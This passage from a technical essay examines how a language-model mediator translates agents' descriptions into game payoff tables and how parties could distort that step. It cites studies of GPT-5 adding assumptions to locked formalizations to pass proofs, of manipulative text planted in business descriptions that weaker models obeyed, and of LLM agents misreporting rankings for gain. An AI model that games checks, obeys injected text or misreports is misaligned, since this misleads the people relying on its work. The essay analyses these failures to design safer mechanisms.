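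The same researchers ran a larger test in *Generative Agents for Multi-Agent Autoformalization of Interaction Scenarios* (2024), with five attempts at each description. They recorded separately whether each program ran and whether its payoffs were right. That distinction matters for a mediator because everyone notices a crash, but wrong payoffs can go unnoticed in a program that runs. One of the games, Hawk-Dove, ranks its four outcomes in the same order as Yield/Dare.

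| Descriptions | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: ran | Payoffs right | GPT-4o: ran | Payoffs right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All games, payoffs as numbers | 88% | 86% | 90% | 86% |
| All games, payoffs in words | 79% | 67% | 91% | 68% |
| Hawk-Dove, payoffs as numbers | 96.4% | 96.4% | 89.1% | 89.1% |
| Hawk-Dove, payoffs in words | 85.7% | 77.8% | 88.1% | 67.8% |

When the Hawk-Dove descriptions contained numbers, every program that ran had the right payoffs, but when they contained only words, nearly a quarter of GPT-4o's programs that ran had wrong payoffs and gave no error. Even this check was lenient, because for descriptions in words the researchers could check only that the payoffs were in the right order, so a table with 7 in place of 8 would have passed.

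Some descriptions are also incomplete. Both models did worst on matching pennies described in words, with about a third of attempts correct. Mensfelt and colleagues suggest that some of the texts stated who won without stating that the other player lost. *OptiLoop* (2026), which describes a system for repairing optimisation models, reports the same problem and lists descriptions with several reasonable readings as a separate class of failure. Even a stronger language model would have to guess in such cases.

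Deng and colleagues report a perfect score on their own 18 games, but they counted a game as solved if at least one of five attempts was right. GPT-4o got all five right in only 11 of the 18 games, and in only 4 of the 11 games in which players can't see everything that has happened. This harder group includes simultaneous games such as Yield/Dare. A mediator can't rely on repeated attempts, because nobody tells it which attempt was right.

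These experiments used models from 2024. Newer tests mostly cover optimisation problems, which are similar because the model also has to turn text into numbers and constraints. The survey *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2026) lists a best result of 97.3% on simple linear programs, 57% on industrial problems and 31.1% on problems that combine many constraints. It also reports that 15% to 54% of the benchmarks' reference answers are wrong.

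Real data makes the task harder. *NLData2Opt* (Liu, Atarashi and colleagues, 2026) moved the numbers out of the problem text and into separate tables. Some tables contained irrelevant columns, and some left out a value that the model had to calculate or forecast. The tested models, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored at most 0.77 out of 1. The score gives partial credit, so an optimum that is 10% off still earns 0.9. A company's agent would face much the same task if it had to work out from the company's traffic logs what a delay costs.

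A model's mathematics and code can agree with each other and still be wrong, because both can leave out the same requirement. In *ORSMT*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) checked whether the mathematics that a model wrote down matched the code it produced for the same problem. The two matched in 43.2% of cases. After automatic repair they matched in 88.2%, but only 40.2% of all outputs both matched and gave the correct answer.

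Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026), in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, found two kinds of unfaithful translation in logic puzzles, and a commitment would catch only one of them. They had a model translate each puzzle into formal statements, locked the translation, and then asked the model for a proof. In 107 of 909 runs, GPT-5 added assumptions to the locked translation, often the conclusion it was supposed to prove. Comparing the two versions exposes this, just as a commitment would expose a changed payoff. DeepSeek-R1 hardly ever changed the locked text. Its errors were in the translation itself, and the proofs still passed. In one case, a language model acting as judge missed that "a design by Max" had been translated as a design that Max adores.

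### Can one party's wording sway the model?

A party might get a favourable table without lying. If Player 1 writes that any delay would be a disaster and Player 2 calmly describes the same delay, the model may give Player 1 larger numbers. Suppose it doubles all of her payoffs. The set of equilibria stays the same, since doubling doesn't change which action she prefers. But the total-payoff rule now counts her points twice, so it selects the equilibrium where Player 1 dares and Player 2 yields in every round. On the original scale, she gets 7 points instead of 5.25, and he gets 2 (own calculation).

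No one seems to have published a test of a party trying this on a model that writes down games, but related experiments suggest it could work.

Wording matters even when nobody is trying to manipulate the model. *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4* (2026) reports that paraphrasing maths problems changed the accuracy of every model tested. Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy fell from 26.4% to about 24% on one set. In *When Words Change the Model* (2025), the researchers added a distracting remark to a disguised Sudoku, and they suspect that the word "maximize" in the remark made the models treat the puzzle as an optimisation problem.

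One-sided text can also move a model's judgement. In *Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains* (2026), three models assessed a political recall after reading ten comments from one side. Comments in favour of the recall moved Claude's average verdict from against to in favour, and comments with a more extreme tone roughly doubled the shift. The experiment tested a political judgement, but putting a number on "a disaster" also takes judgement, so one-sided text might shift that number too.

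A party could also hide instructions in its message. In the simulated economy of *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), businesses put manipulative text into their descriptions. Frontier models largely resisted, while weaker ones often sent all their payments to the manipulator.

The operator can limit the damage by giving each agent's message to a separate copy of the model, so that Player 1's text never reaches the copy that writes Player 2's payoffs. Player 1 can still inflate her own payoffs.

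### Who should write the numbers?

The most direct remedy is for each agent to fill in and sign its own payoff table. If the payoffs are private, each agent instead signs a commitment to them, and the proof uses both commitments. The operator then can't invent or alter a payoff, and the mediator's language model doesn't have to interpret any. If Player 1 later complains that the 7 should have been an 8, Player 2 can point to Player 1's signature.

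The problem remains after signing, because Player 1's own agent now has to turn "we really need this backup done by six" into a number, and that agent may also be a language model. But the agent has more information about its company than a mediator does, and it can request more. Once it has the mediator's distribution, it can also recalculate its own obedience constraints using its best estimate of its payoffs before it follows any advice.

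A fixed input form makes signing easier. For the network link, each company would enter four numbers in the same unit, one for each combination of speeds. Ordinary code can read the form, so emotional language has no effect. But a fixed form is less flexible, because a form with two speeds has no field for "send overnight".

Li and Hai (2026), in *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models*, describe a compromise in which one pass of a language model lists every number in the text and labels its role, such as a cost or a capacity. A second pass writes the optimisation problem using only the labels, and ordinary code fills in the numbers. The model can still use a number in the wrong place, but it can't miscopy an 8 as a 7 while building the problem. For a mediator, this would work only when the agents give their payoffs as numbers.

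### Checking a draft

If a language model does write the table, the mediator can translate it back into prose for the agents to approve. Ordinary code should do this translation, because a language model might describe the intended game instead of the one in the table. The code would use fixed sentences such as "If you send at full speed and the other company sends at half speed, you get 7."

A tired reader or a careless agent may approve a payoff of 7 without thinking, so it would help to explain what depends on the number. In Yield/Dare, the message could add, "If this is really worth more than 7 to you, you will sometimes do better by ignoring our advice." With equal thirds, the limit would be 8. The solver can calculate these limits from the obedience constraints, but if payoffs are private, sharing the limits could reveal something about the other player.

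Several models could also write the table independently. If they disagree about an entry, the mediator asks the agents which version is right. Agreement is less informative than disagreement, because the models may all misread an ambiguous sentence in the same way. When Li and Hai took a majority vote over eight drafts from a small model, accuracy on one set of word problems rose only from 35.1% to 39.3%, although at least one draft was right for 50.6% of the problems. With a stronger model, how they chose among the drafts made almost no difference.

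A second model can review the drafts instead. In the same study, DeepSeek-V4-flash caught 96.5% of the small model's wrong drafts, but it also rejected 35.6% of the drafts that gave the correct answer. So many false alarms would make it a bad way to reach a final decision, but they may be acceptable for a mediator, since each one only requires an agent to look at its table again.

Li and Hai's own tests change a number in the draft, solve the draft again and check that the result moves in the right direction. For example, a larger budget should never make the best plan worse. The tests need no second model and no correct answer to compare with. If the labels for the numbers are right, the tests never raise a false alarm on a correct draft.

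But the tests miss some errors, including one that looks a lot like the misread payoff. If a number in a draft is consistently too large or too small by some factor, the draft passes every test that changes one quantity at a time. Only swapping two interchangeable items can expose the error. In Yield/Dare, the two companies are in the same position, so swapping them should leave the table unchanged. This test would catch a draft with 7 for Player 1 and 8 for Player 2, but not one with 7 for both. When the tests were based only on the draft, they also caught none of the drafts with a missing constraint, since a missing line leaves nothing to test. A missing action would probably be just as hard to find.

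### Proving the translation

The operator could use a small language model as the parser and prove its inference. At the speeds Gailly and colleagues report for GPT-2 and Gemma 3, this would take a minute or so for a table of about a hundred tokens. The proof would show that the operator didn't tamper with the draft, but the draft could still be wrong, and a model this small would probably make more mistakes than a large one.

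Another weakness of a fixed public parser is that Player 1 can run it on her own computer, try a thousand versions of her message and send the one that gives her the best table. Having agents read and sign their tables protects them better than a fixed parser does and takes less computation.

Proving the translation makes more sense when ordinary code does the translating. The two-phase protocol by Ke and colleagues, described earlier, is a good template because its virtual machine also commits to the translation, which ties the second proof to the first. The researchers measured the two phases separately, so their performance figures don't cover the whole chain.

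For a mediator, the input would be the signed forms. Turning them into a linear program for the game with 30 speeds takes about 52,000 subtractions, or roughly a million processor cycles, which should add about a second of proving time (own estimate). The virtual machine could also calculate the payoffs. If the companies agree on a price for each delayed gigabyte, the machine can prove that it applied this price to the signed traffic records, so nobody has to trust a language model with the kind of calculation that lowered scores in *NLData2Opt*.

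This works because a form has exactly one correct translation. No proof can cover the step from an English sentence to the form, because the sentence may have several correct translations.

### When an agent lies

All of these remedies assume that the agents want the table to be right, but in the first example Player 1 can benefit from the mistake. With the 8 written correctly, the best equilibrium has both players yield with probability 0.4, only Player 2 dare with probability 0.4 and only Player 1 dare with probability 0.2, which gives Player 1 an average of 4.8 points. With the mistaken 7 in the table, she can ignore the advice, dare every time and average 6 for as long as Player 2 keeps obeying (own calculations). If she noticed the error in the draft, she would therefore have a reason to sign without reporting it.

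No proof can show that an agent reported its true preferences, because there is nothing to compare the report with. A signature on the report shows only who made it.

Some language-model agents misreport when it benefits them. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) tested agents in markets where each participant submits a ranking and a fixed procedure makes the matches. Under a procedure that rewards misreporting, some agents submitted false rankings and got better matches. Under a more complicated procedure, false rankings often hurt the agents that submitted them, and the researchers couldn't tell whether those agents had misunderstood the rules or tried to be too clever. A mediator that receives a wrong table has the same difficulty telling a lie from a mistake.

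Simple corrections don't stop lies. The mediator could rescale every table to run from 0 to 7, so that doubling the payoffs has no effect. But Player 1 could then claim that she gets 7 for daring when Player 2 yields and 0 otherwise. Under the total-payoff rule, the mediator would again tell her to dare and Player 2 to yield in every round (own calculation).

### Making honesty the best choice

The standard answer is the communication equilibrium, which Roger Myerson and Françoise Forges developed in the 1980s. Players first report their private information to the mediator and then receive recommendations, and no player can gain by lying, disobeying or doing both. According to the revelation principle, which Zhang and Sandholm use in their method, any outcome that players could reach through a more complicated exchange of messages is also possible when they report honestly and obey.

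A player's private information is called her type. Suppose that Player 1's true type is t, that she considers reporting r, and that Player 2 has type s with probability π(s). She can also make a plan δ, which gives the action she will actually play after each recommendation. Honesty and obedience are her best choice if, for every t, r and δ,

Σ over s, a, b of π(s) × p(a, b | t, s) × u(a, b, t) ≥ Σ over s, a, b of π(s) × p(a, b | r, s) × u(δ(a), b, t)

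The left side is her expected payoff if she reports t and obeys, and the right side is her expected payoff if she reports r and follows her plan. When r equals t, her report is honest and she can deviate only by disobeying, so the inequality reduces to the obedience condition.

Suppose that only Player 1 has private information, and that daring against a player who yields is equally likely to be worth 7 or 8 to her. A mediator that only solved the reported game would fail, because Player 1 would report 7 when her true payoff is 8, and then dare. She does better by both lying and disobeying than by doing either alone. She gets 4.8 if she is honest and obeys, 5.5 if she lies and obeys, and 6 if she lies and disobeys.

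The best communication equilibrium for this example ignores Player 1's report of her type. The mediator always uses the distribution for a payoff of 8, with probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and the average total payoff is 10.3. If Player 1 could prove her type, the best average total would be about 10.63, so the players lose about a third of a point per round because she might lie (own calculations).

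The agents also have to agree in advance on which types are possible and how likely each one is. If they get these probabilities wrong, a player may gain by lying. The linear program also grows, and with 30 speeds and four types for each company, it needs 16 × 900 = 14,400 probabilities instead of 900.

The extra size matters less because the operator can publish the certificate, and the agents can check it once without cryptography. Publishing it doesn't reveal what the players actually report, because the program lists every report they could make. Only the reports and the draw have to stay secret in each round, so each round's proof is small, as it was for certificates prepared in advance.

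Evidence can replace some of these constraints. If players must support their reports with signed equipment records, as described earlier, the mediator only has to discourage players from withholding them. In the example, it could tell Player 2 to dare whenever Player 1 refused to show her records, so Player 1 would get at most 2 points by refusing.

Records can't cover everything. The equipment can sign a statement that 40 gigabytes are waiting to be sent, but it can't measure how much the company would mind if the data didn't arrive until tomorrow.
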